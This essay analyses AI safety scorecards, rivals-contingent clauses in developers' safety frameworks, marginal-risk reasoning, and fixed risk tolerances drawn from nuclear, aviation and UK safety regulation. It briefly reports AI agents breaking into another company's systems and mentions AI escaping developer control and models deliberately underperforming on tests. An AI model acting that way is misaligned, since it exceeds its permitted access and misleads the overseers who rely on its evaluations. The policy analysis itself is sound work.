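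Test conditions also affect the score. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through the developer's own service, but it runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, on its own systems without safety classifiers. This is a sensible way to imitate misuse, since someone who wants to misuse an open-weight model could run it without any filters. A proprietary model's score may therefore partly reflect the company's filters, while an open-weight model's score reflects only the model.

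A model can do well on these tests even if its developer has no plan for when a later model becomes dangerous. The reverse is also possible. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores in the AI Safety Index don't certify how safely a particular model performs in use. A business choosing a chatbot and a regulator worried about a catastrophe should probably look at different scorecards.

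### Why Meta and Google DeepMind change places

SaferAI ranks Meta just above Google DeepMind, while two broader scorecards put Google DeepMind clearly ahead. One, Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch, treats a company's safety framework as one part of its assessment. The other is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, and its figures below come from the July 2026 edition.

| | SaferAI | AI Lab Watch | AI Safety Index |
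|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 21% | 5% | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 20% | C |

The difference comes mainly from what each scorecard counts. SaferAI gave Meta credit for describing how its models could contribute to specific catastrophes, such as an automated break-in to a well-protected company network, and for its plans to monitor models after release. It marked Google DeepMind down for relying on words such as "may". Stelling and colleagues point out that the other scorecards also include evidence such as safety research and model cards, which SaferAI leaves out.

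The AI Safety Index's grades support this explanation. Google DeepMind and Meta are almost level on safety frameworks, with a C and a C-, but Google DeepMind is further ahead on information sharing (B- to D+) and current harms (C to D-). Most of its lead therefore comes from areas that SaferAI doesn't grade. Berg and colleagues would call this a difference of scope.

SaferAI's ranking of Meta above Google DeepMind is also fragile. Meta scores higher on three of the four groups of criteria, but Google DeepMind leads on risk treatment, by 27% to 20%. If risk treatment counted for a third of the total instead of a quarter, and the other three groups shared the rest equally, Google DeepMind would be slightly ahead. Two or three marginal grading decisions could also reverse the order. With 65 criteria, the average criterion is worth about 1.5% of the total, so raising one mark from 25% to 50%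 adds about 0.4 points.

SaferAI's ranking is more useful for finding out what a company has committed to, and the broader scorecards for judging its record.

Scorecards may agree partly because they share criteria. Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) is a score sheet whose headings and numbering closely match SaferAI's, including criterion 2.1.1.1, on whether a company has defined how much risk it will accept. Meta scored 36% on that sheet and Google DeepMind 31%, the same order as in SaferAI's study. If the AI Safety Index drew on SaferAI's criteria, Anthropic's first place on both scorecards is weaker evidence than first place on two independent ones would be.

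## Where comparison with rivals enters company policies and law

A scorecard with fixed criteria can still adopt a relative standard from the policy it grades. Suppose a company promises to keep its safeguards stronger than those of its least careful rival. A grader might give the promise high marks because it is clear and outsiders can check it. If that rival drops half its safeguards, the company can drop some of its own without breaking the promise. The wording and the grade stay the same, but the public has less protection.

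Several large developers have included competitor-contingent clauses in their safety frameworks, which let them relax or reconsider a safeguard because of what their rivals do. Stelling and colleagues found that several of the twelve companies they studied measure risk relative to competitors, and they warn that this could weaken standards across the industry.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic said its safety levels required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the old policy matched levels of capability with the protections needed to keep risk acceptable. This was an absolute standard, but from October 2024 Anthropic reserved the right to lower its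 safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's scaling policy, from February 2026, made the comparison with rivals central. The current text, version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July. In it, Anthropic explains that the old policy aimed to bring "absolute risk levels to acceptable levels" whatever other developers did. The company now separates its own plans, which it expects to carry out regardless of rivals, from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. It writes of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

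An appendix contains three commitments that depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, unless it stops believing it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk | To delay as needed until its own overall protection is at least as good as theirs |
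| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic counts a model as "highly capable" if it could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if research done by AI had plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress.

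The table leaves out a close race in which at least one competitor can't show that it has contained the risk. Anthropic makes no promise to delay in that case, which may well be the most likely one. It writes that it "would strongly consider" pausing in situations the table doesn't cover, and it clarified in April 2026 that it may do so, but outsiders can't hold it to a promise to consider pausing.

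Anthropic's duty to delay can also end if a competitor catches up. Anthropic then no longer has a significant lead and may proceed, even though its model is just as dangerous as before.

Comparison with rivals can also make a policy stricter. Anthropic has committed to match a competitor's better safeguard, and so to copy the best practice it can find. SaferAI's peer ceiling follows the same logic.

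Anthropic also has to keep reporting on absolute risk. Every three to six months it publishes a report on the danger that remains after its safeguards, and it has promised to admit when a model poses a significant risk even if rivals' models pose a similar one. If comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the report needs approval from the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the directors.

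### OpenAI's conditions for lowering a safeguard

When OpenAI updated its framework in April 2025, it said it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". Fortune (2025) reported that the statement drew criticism.

The clause in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is narrower than that sentence suggests. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that a rival has developed or released such a system. It may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area only under these conditions:

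- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

Public acknowledgement is useful because it would tell outsiders that OpenAI had used the clause. The requirement to keep stronger safeguards than the rival protects less, since the rival may have almost none. If every developer had the same clause, they could all lower their safeguards to just above those of the least careful one. The main protection is therefore the condition that overall risk not increase meaningfully, and OpenAI itself decides whether an increase is meaningful.

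OpenAI also compares itself with rivals in a less visible way. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, assesses whether a model's safeguards are sufficient before release. Among other factors, the panel considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", meaning rivals' dangerous models and the safeguards on them. OpenAI does not attach the three conditions to this step.

The clause may not last much longer, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the framework to the company's newest model and linked to the April 2025 announcement.

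### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind warned in its framework of February 2025 that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. That month, Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack if it couldn't reduce the risk. Read literally, the promise would not cover a model that only matched a rival's.

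Both companies have since updated their frameworks. In the July 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute reports one reviewer's view that Google DeepMind has effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework and that Meta has also backslid. Reviewers found the same weakness at "all the developers": "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices".

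### How small increases add up

Companies often justify these clauses by citing marginal risk, the extra danger a model adds to what is already available. If anyone can download a model that explains how to attack a power grid, a second model that explains it equally well adds little danger. Marginal risk is the right measure for deciding whether one more release would make things worse, but it tracks overall danger poorly because every release changes what is already available.

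Suppose that the chance of a catastrophic attack without AI is 1% a year, and that every developer releases a model only if it raises the current chance by no more than a tenth.

1. The first developer's model raises the chance from 1% to 1.1%. The developer judges this to be small and releases the model.
2. The second developer counts the first model as already available, so it measures from 1.1%. Its model raises the chance to 1.21%, which is again a tenth.
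3. The third developer measures from 1.21%, and so on.

| Release | Chance before | Chance after | Increase over the last release | Increase over the original 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00% | 1.10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1.10% | 1.21% | 10% | 21% |
| 5 | 1.46% | 1.61% | 10% | 61% |
| 10 | 2.36% | 2.59% | 10% | 159% |
| 24 | 8.95% | 9.85% | 10% | 885% |

Four developers that each release three models a year would reach the last row in two years. The chance of an attack would be almost ten times what it was at the start, although nobody had broken the rule. (The example assumes that defences don't improve in the meantime. If they do, the total grows more slowly.)

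A fixed baseline prevents this. If the rule allowed no more than a tenth above the original 1%, the second release would fail. OpenAI uses a fixed baseline in one of its thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, which is based on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. That threshold helps determine whether a model is dangerous enough to need special safeguards, but OpenAI takes rivals' current models into account when it decides whether the safeguards are sufficient.

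With a fixed baseline, as with a carbon budget, someone has to decide how to share the allowance. In the example, the first developer uses up all of it.

Measuring marginal risk can also hide danger when two companies release models at the same time. Suppose either model alone would raise the yearly chance of an attack from 1% to 3%, and both together would raise it no further. If one company withdrew its model, the chance would stay at 3% because the other model would still be available. Each company can truthfully claim that its marginal risk is zero, even though together they have added two percentage points.

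Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as an argument that takes into account the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The word "unavoidably" is accurate for a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, since nobody can take it back, but less accurate for a commercial service that a rival could switch off tomorrow. If two rivals each describe the other's risk as unavoidable, neither has a reason to switch off its own service.

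### The argument against pausing alone

The companies' best defence is that a lone pause could make the world less safe. Anthropic argues that if one developer stopped to improve its safety measures while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that stopped would be less able to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation hasn't arisen yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

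Whether the argument holds depends on how much of its lead a developer loses by pausing. In an invented example, a careful developer has an 80% chance of building an extremely powerful system first, and a careless rival has a 20% chance. The risk of catastrophe is 2% if the careful developer is first and 10% if the rival is.

| | Chance that the careless rival is first | Careful developer's risk | Overall risk |
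|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 20% | 2% | 3.6% |
| Pause that costs little of the lead | 25% | 1% | 3.25% |
| Pause that costs much of the lead | 40% | 1% | 4.6% |

In this example, pausing halves the careful developer's own risk and is worth it as long as the rival's chance of being first stays below about 29%. A company relying on the argument should therefore explain how long the pause would be, what it would achieve and how much progress the company would lose relative to its rivals. It should also explain why it believes it is the careful one, because its rivals may believe the same about themselves, and if they all use this reasoning, none of them will pause.

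OpenAI showed in 2026 that a company can pause alone for at least a few weeks. In July, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and kept on hold its largest planned run of one type of training. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirmed that the company had also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and that its new safety requirements slow releases.

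*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, OpenAI said its pause had hurt it competitively and that it didn't know whether other developers had comparable standards. OpenAI wants the industry to adopt shared standards so that more careful companies aren't at a disadvantage, but it hasn't settled how they would be enforced. Anthropic also delayed the early training of new models by six weeks, though it said the decision was unrelated to safety incidents.

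These pauses weaken the claim that no company can stop unless its rivals do too. They don't show whether a company could keep one up for a year, and the companies could end them whenever they chose.

The AI Safety Index reviewers worked from evidence up to 3 June 2026, so they couldn't consider OpenAI's later pauses. One reviewer judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the Future of Life Institute recommends that Anthropic reverse it. Although no company has offered to go first, the institute also notes that leading developers now say they would support a pause only if several well-funded companies, including some in the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify.

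Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* cautions that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Anthropic itself describes the change in its policy, so readers don't need the reviewers to confirm that the pledges have changed. The reviewers' opinions matter more on whether the change was justified.

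### When the law relies on companies' own policies

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. Stelling and colleagues report that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. If the framework allows the company to lower a safeguard because of a rival, the company could argue that lowering it complies with the framework. A law with a fixed penalty can therefore include a relative standard, as a scorecard can.

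The effect depends on which document the state enforces. OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework in May to explain how its practices meet the requirements of California and the European Union. Anthropic also uses separate documents where legal requirements differ from its policy.

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Developers can show that they comply by signing and following a code of practice published in July 2025. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) to illustrate what a company's framework under the code might look like. METR stresses that the example isn't a recommendation and may not fully comply.

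### "State-of-the-art" evaluations

The EU code requires developers to use "state-of-the-art" methods when they test models for serious risks. METR quotes the definition as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice".

The standard is relative because the best available methods change. It compares a developer with those methods, not with the average company, and it includes research that perhaps no company uses yet. If every developer started testing less thoroughly, the standard shouldn't fall, because the better methods would still exist. A developer that keeps using the same tests may eventually fail the standard as researchers find better ones.

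California's wording gives more weight to what companies already do. METR quotes a provision that requires a developer to describe how it incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". Companies can keep those best practices undemanding by not agreeing on stricter ones.

Even the European wording mainly covers how well a developer looks for danger. A developer could run the best tests in the world and still have a model that is too dangerous to release. To decide whether it is, the developer needs a risk tolerance, which is a limit on how much risk it will accept.

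### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

The EU code also reduces some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. In METR's example framework, the developer of such a model doesn't have to repeat the full risk assessment every six months or give independent evaluators access to the model after release. This avoids using scarce testing time on a model similar to one the developer already understands.

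The protection depends on the choice of reference model. Under the code, the reference model must have passed the full risk assessment or been on the market before the code appeared. The developer must know it well and have no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model must not introduce a materially different danger, and it must score no higher than the reference model on relevant tests, apart from minor differences.

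This is stricter than asking whether a model adds much to what rivals already offer, because a dangerous model doesn't become a suitable reference just by being available. However, the developer first judges whether the reference model's risk is acceptable. If it later used each "similarly safe" model as the reference for the next, the minor differences could also add up. Comparing every new model with the original reference would avoid this.

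The code's security rules compare models with the market more directly. METR's framework requires strong protection against theft unless a model is less capable than one anyone can download. The reasoning is based on marginal risk, since a thief gains little by stealing a model that is worse than a free one. But as free models improve, developers may drop strong protection for more of their own models, even if those models are as dangerous as before.

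### The tugboats without radios

*The T.J. Hooper* (1932) is an American court case about low industry standards. In March 1928, the tugboats Hooper and Montrose were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their captains missed the storm warnings that other captains heard in time to take shelter. The owner's defence was that tug companies didn't generally supply receivers.

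Judge Learned Hand accepted that only one company equipped its tugs with radio receivers, but still held the owner liable. A reliable receiver was cheap, and a tug with a slow, heavy tow had much to gain from a weather forecast. Hand wrote that an entire industry may have been too slow to adopt a useful device, that courts must ultimately decide what care is due, and that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

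Hand wrote that "in most cases reasonable prudence is in fact common prudence", so what other companies do is still evidence of what is reasonable. American courts have often given more weight to the customs of doctors than to those of tugboat owners, and AI developers might ask for similar treatment, arguing that their work is too technical for a court to judge.

If a court applied Hand's reasoning to AI, it could find a developer negligent even if no competitor was more careful. No company in SaferAI's study promised to let outside evaluators report independently, but that wouldn't excuse any of them if the court found that independent reporting was cheap, available and likely to have prevented the harm. The court would normally consider this only after the harm, and compensation would be of little use after a large enough catastrophe.

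## Setting a fixed limit on the risk an AI developer may create

Judge Hand decided how careful the tugboat owner should have been only after the barges had sunk. Regulators of reactors, aircraft and chemical plants try to decide how careful operators must be before an accident happens, partly by stating the largest chance of one they will tolerate. The equivalent for an AI developer is a risk tolerance, stated as a probability and a severity of harm.

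### Core damage in nuclear reactors

The usual figure for American reactors is a 1 in 10,000 chance per reactor per year that an accident damages the core, which holds the fuel. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted its safety goals in 1986 in a policy statement that aimed for no severe core damage at any American plant but set no numerical goal for it (NRC, 1997). Commissioner Bernthal suggested 1 in 10,000 in his separate comments, and the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety proposed the same figure in 1987.

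The committee later asked the NRC to make the figure a fundamental goal instead of a subsidiary one, and the NRC refused in 2000. One consideration in the voting record (NRC, 2000) was that the NRC's mission is to protect the public and the environment, while the operator is responsible for the safety of the reactor itself. Core damage comes one step before harm to the public, and the containment building may still keep the radiation in. A limit on an earlier step is easier to check, but its usefulness depends on how closely that step is linked to the harm.

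Operators estimate the chance of core damage through probabilistic risk assessment. Engineers start with an event such as a burst pipe, list the safety systems that would then have to work, and estimate how often each fails. They then add up the chances of all the sequences that end in core damage. The NRC endorses an industry standard for these assessments and uses them when it decides on changes to a plant's licence. But the NRC says its safety goals are for general guidance and "not to make specific licensing decisions", so a plant doesn't automatically lose its licence if its estimate is above 1 in 10,000.

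The figure also applies to each reactor separately. If a country had 100 reactors at the limit, the chance of core damage in at least one of them would be about 1% a year, or 33% over 40 years.

### Failures per flight hour

For large aircraft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets stricter limits for worse outcomes. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives these approximate figures for each way in which an aircraft's systems can fail:

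| Effect of the failure on people on board | Highest acceptable chance per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Physical distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people | 1 in 10 million |
| Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The strictest figure goes back to the British aviation regulator's work on the supersonic airliner Concorde in the 1960s. The regulator reasoned as follows:

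1. A severe accident happens about once in a million flight hours.
2. The aircraft's own systems cause roughly a tenth of these accidents, so Concorde's systems should cause fewer than one in 10 million flight hours.
3. An aircraft has no more than 100 ways to suffer a catastrophic failure of its systems, so each of them may have a chance of at most 1 in a billion.

The first step seems to describe how safe flying already was, in which case the limit started as a comparison with other aircraft. The limit is absolute now because the number has stayed the same since Concorde. The third step is an assumption, made because checking the total for every hazard was impractical.

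*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) cites this limit as a model for AI and treats it as the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, one in 114,155 years of continuous flying. This makes aviation's standard look stricter than it is, because the limit applies to each possible catastrophic failure separately. An aircraft with 100 possible failures of this kind, each exactly at the limit, could have a catastrophic accident about once in 1,142 years of flying. The limit also leaves out pilots' mistakes, which the FAA doesn't think anyone can usefully quantify yet, and the agency says its figures are not goals for the accident rate.

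The manufacturer has to show that its design complies, using safety analyses and, where necessary, tests. A low estimated probability of failure generally isn't enough. The design must also ensure that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, with narrow exceptions, and the manufacturer must justify its data and assumptions. If it can't validate them, as may happen with a new kind of system, the FAA wants extra caution in the analysis or the design.

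Even aviation uses practice standards where risk standards don't work. For certain cabin safety equipment, the FAA requires particular design features or reliability tests instead of relying on probabilities, because evacuations happen in too many different ways for anyone to calculate how likely the equipment is to fail when passengers need it. Complex software has too many possible states to test them all, but manufacturers can use a disciplined development process to reduce errors.

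### Britain's limits on the risk of death

The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) starts from a person's chance of being killed. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) divides risks into three regions.

| Yearly chance that an activity kills a given person | How HSE regards it |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Unacceptable whatever the benefits, with rare exceptions |
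| Between that limit and 1 in a million | Tolerable if the company has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable |

The upper limits come from HSE's document on nuclear power stations, which it first wrote in 1988 on the recommendation of Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor. HSE acknowledges that the limits "rarely bite". It derived them for the activities hardest to control, and most industries do much better. For example, the death rate in construction was 1 in 21,438 in 1999/2000.

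HSE has a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once. The chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site should be no more than 1 in 5,000 a year. This limit comes from a decision about the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on their danger, and ministers decided that the risk, after some improvements, was just tolerable. The limit therefore rests on a judgement by ministers, who answer to voters, but they made that judgement only about Canvey Island.

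Operators of the most dangerous chemical sites show compliance in a safety report. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, now withdrawn, told inspectors how to judge these reports. An operator in the middle region had to answer two questions: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" It could refuse a reasonable measure only if the cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The guidance valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008, and mentioned a suggestion that operators close to the upper limit might have to spend up to ten times the benefit. Such an operator might then have to spend up to £1.65 million on a measure expected to prevent 0.1 deaths. Operators also had to follow established good practice whatever their risk estimates showed.

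HSE describes its limits as guidelines rather than rigid benchmarks. In June 2025, HSE wrote that it was moving the framework to new web pages and did not intend to change its principles.

A limit on the risk to each person would be far too weak for a danger that affects everyone. If a technology exposed all 8 billion people to a 1 in a million risk of death each year, that risk would be broadly acceptable under HSE's table, although the technology would kill about 8,000 people a year. An AI developer would need a limit on the total harm, like the one for industrial sites.

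### From a risk tolerance to a safeguard

Campos and colleagues, most of them at SaferAI, adapted these methods to AI. SaferAI's 65 criteria come from their framework, which has four main steps.

The first is to set the risk tolerance. In one of the framework's examples, the chance that a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, helps someone damage critical infrastructure must not exceed 10% a year. Campos and colleagues would eventually like to state the severity in numbers, such as deaths or money lost, instead of describing it as "damage critical infrastructure". They think regulators should set the tolerance through a democratic process. Until regulators do, they want developers to publish their own after consulting the public, and to justify any large departure from what other industries accept.

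Next, the developer breaks each path to harm into steps, much as nuclear engineers do. To attack a company with an AI model's help, for instance, a criminal group has to find a weakness in its network, write the malicious software and get it past the defences. Experts estimate how likely each step is and how much the model would help.

The developer then picks a danger signal and a matching safeguard level, which Campos and colleagues call a key risk indicator and a key control indicator. The danger signal is something the developer can measure, such as the model's score on a test of hacking skills. The safeguard level might be how hard it is to steal the model, or how often people get around its refusals. Together they form a rule that if the model reaches a given score, the safeguards must reach a given level. In a fictional example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking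 challenges, needs the third level on a published scale of security against theft. This rule is meant to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year.

Finally, if the developer can't reach the safeguard level, it stops development until it can. Campos and colleagues want most of the preparation done before the final training run, when there is less commercial pressure to release the model. The tests have to continue during training, because an AI that escapes its developer's control could do harm before its release, and after release, because better tools can make an existing model more dangerous.

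The tolerance in this framework is the total risk that society accepts from AI, so somebody also has to divide it among developers, as with a carbon budget. Each developer then has to divide its share among its models and among different dangers. The Concorde calculation divided risk in this way, and it depended on the assumption that there were no more than 100 ways to fail. If an AI developer lists ten paths to harm and there are thirty, its total risk could exceed the tolerance even if every listed path stays within its limit. Campos and colleagues recommend open-ended testing, by staff and outsiders, to look for dangers missing from the list.

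### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer wants to release a model that could help people carry out a biological attack. The regulator's limit for this danger is 20 expected deaths a year, meaning the average over many years, most of which would have no deaths at all. The formula is:

Expected deaths a year = attempts a year × chance that an attempt succeeds because of the model × deaths per success

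If the model had no safeguards, 100 people a year would try to use it for an attack. The chance that the model turns one of these attempts into a success is 0.1%, and a success kills 1,000 people:

100 × 0.001 × 1,000 = 100 expected deaths a year

This is five times the limit. The safeguards therefore have to stop at least 80% of the attempts:

Share that safeguards must stop = 1 − limit / expected deaths without safeguards

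The chance of success depends on how capable the model is. Suppose that experts have worked out what a model's score on a biology test implies about that chance. The regulator can then require a safeguard level for each score:

| Score on the biology test | Chance that an attempt succeeds because of the model | Expected deaths a year without safeguards | Share of attempts that safeguards must stop |
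|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.1% | 100 | 80% |
| 60% | 0.2% | 200 | 90% |
| 80% | 1% | 1,000 | 98% |

If the best safeguards available stop 95% of attempts, the developer can release a model that scores 60% but not one that scores 80%. Campos and colleagues write that any two of the tolerance, the danger signal and the safeguard level determine the third. They add that few safeguards exist against the worst dangers, so in practice a developer can mainly adjust how capable its models are.

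The calculation doesn't involve rivals as long as the developer compares the attacker's chances with those of someone who has no AI. Counting only what the model adds beyond rivals' models would bring back the problem of marginal risk. However, if five developers shared the 20-death limit equally, this developer's limit would be four deaths. Its safeguards would then have to stop 96% of attempts even for the least capable model in the table.

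### How wide the answer becomes

Suppose the developer's model scores 40% and its safeguards stop 90% of attempts. Ten attempts a year then get past the safeguards, and the expected number of deaths falls to ten, half the limit. But nobody knows the three factors precisely. The next table shows what happens if each could be ten times lower or higher.

| Factor | Low | Best guess | High | Expected deaths a year if only this factor changes |
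|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that get past the safeguards | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1 to 100 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds because of the model | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 1 to 100 |
| Deaths per success | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1 to 100 |
| All three together | | | | 0.01 to 10,000 |

If all three factors are at their lowest, the model causes one death a century on average. At their highest, it causes 10,000 a year, a million times as many.

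The three guesses are unlikely to all be wrong by that much in the same direction, unless the errors share a cause. The following estimate assumes that each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, that the errors are independent, and that a guess is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. If the errors also follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for expected deaths is about 0.2 to 540 a year. That range spans much less than a factor of a million, but the limit of 20 is still well inside it.

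Under the same assumptions, the chance that the true figure exceeds the limit is about 39%. The median of the possible figures is ten deaths a year, but the average is about 189 because a few very bad possibilities raise it. A regulator that used the median would approve the model, and one that used the average would reject it. Whoever sets a numerical limit therefore has to specify which of these figures must stay below it, or developers will choose the one that suits them.

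The independence assumption is also doubtful. Experts who underestimate how capable models are may underestimate both how many people will try an attack and how many will succeed.

### What developers have published

Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve companies they studied scored below 25% on defining risk tolerances. The companies often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes numbers for deaths and damage but no probability, so it is only part of a risk tolerance.

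A company that doesn't state its risk tolerance still has one, because releasing a model with certain safeguards means accepting whatever risk remains. Publishing the tolerance as a number would let outsiders see how much risk the company accepts and make it easier to notice if it later accepted more. Companies may avoid publishing a number partly for this reason, and partly because a statement like "we accept a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths a year" would bring bad publicity. Aircraft manufacturers avoid this problem because the regulator chooses the number for them.

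Developers have come closer to the last step of the method. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training in August 2026 while it was strengthening its safeguards. This resembles stopping when a safeguard level isn't reached, but OpenAI itself decided which safeguards were enough and didn't tie the decision to a published limit on the probability of harm.

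The methods for estimating the risk are also unfinished. Campos and colleagues admit in a footnote to their Cybench example that linking a test score to a probability of harm "remains challenging". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a survey from April 2026, covers unsolved problems at every stage from planning to mitigation. It cautions that progress is what made many of them visible, so a long list of problems in one area doesn't mean that area is further behind than others.

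### Safety cases

A developer can try to show that it meets a limit by writing a safety case, which is a structured argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to industries where accidents can kill people. The safety report for a British chemical site serves a similar purpose.

In the worked example, the main claim would be that the model causes fewer than 20 expected deaths a year. The developer would have to support it with several smaller claims:

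- No more than 100 people a year will try to misuse the model for an attack. The evidence might be past attempts and the number of users whose accounts the developer has closed.
- The model raises the chance of success by no more than 0.1 percentage points. The evidence might be a trial in which some volunteers do harmless laboratory tasks with the model's help and others do them without it.
- The safeguards stop at least 90% of attempts. The evidence might be how often hired experts got past them.

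A reviewer can then challenge the weakest claim, for example if the volunteers had only two days and a real attacker could have a year. Setting out the claims is more useful than giving a single number, because a reader can see which evidence would have to be wrong for the conclusion to fail.

Stelling and colleagues list three types of argument that safety cases for advanced AI typically use. A developer can argue that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model has it, or that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. The first type gets weaker as models improve, and it can fail if a model deliberately does badly on a test, a possibility they mention. The third type is needed to address the danger that a model acts against its developer's wishes. The formula in the worked example doesn't fit that danger well, because there are no human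 attackers to count.

Campos and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that nobody had yet shown how to give strong assurance that a large language model with dangerous abilities won't cause harm. A safety case can organise the evidence, but it can't supply missing evidence. It also needs a limit that defines "safe enough". Without one, the developer can write a well-structured argument that the risk is acceptable and decide for itself what "acceptable" means.

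### Whether anyone can estimate the risk

One objection is that these probabilities are guesses. Nuclear engineers have records of how often pumps and valves fail, but nobody has a comparable record of AI-assisted biological attacks. Unlike mechanical failures, attacks are also deliberate, and attackers look for the weakest safeguard. A precise number could make a guess seem like a measurement, and a company under pressure could adjust its guesses until the total fell below the limit.

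The older industries have a milder version of the same difficulty. The FAA doesn't quantify pilots' errors, the NRC doesn't base specific licensing decisions on its safety goals, and HSE tells its readers to interpret its limits with common sense. None of them relies on the number alone, but they can draw on decades of experience with similar machines, which AI developers don't have.

One reply is to use ranges instead of single numbers. A wide range can still settle the matter if nearly all of it is on one side of the limit. Suppose the regulator in the example applied HSE's limit for industrial sites, and extended it to larger accidents with the rule in HSE's withdrawn guidance, under which an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. An attack that kills 1,000 people could then have a chance of at most 1 in 100,000 a year. The best guess in the example is 1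 in 100, a thousand times too high. The model would meet the limit only if all three factors were ten times lower than the best guess, so a regulator could reject it despite the uncertainty. (HSE warns that its limit may not suit very different kinds of risk. A model that hundreds of millions of people use may also bring larger benefits than a chemical plant.)

Ranges don't help when the limit falls inside them, as with the 20 deaths. The range is also a judgement, and experts who have never seen the kind of attack in question may misjudge how far off their estimates could be.

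Another option is to put the burden of proof on the developer, as the FAA does with manufacturers, and require it to show that even the upper end of its range is below the limit. In the example, the upper end of the 90% range is 540 deaths, so the safeguards would have to stop about 99.6% of attempts instead of 90%. The developer would have to pay for either those stronger safeguards or better evidence to narrow the range, so its ignorance would not expose the public to more danger.

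This rule can reward overconfidence. If a second developer had the same best guesses but claimed each was accurate to within a factor of three, the upper end of its range would be about 67 deaths, and its safeguards would have to stop only 97% of attempts. Somebody independent would need to check the ranges as well as the best guesses. The burden of proof could also amount to a ban if no safeguards can stop 99.6% of attempts. A ban may be right for a sufficiently dangerous model, but if it applied in only one country, careless developers elsewhere could take the lead.

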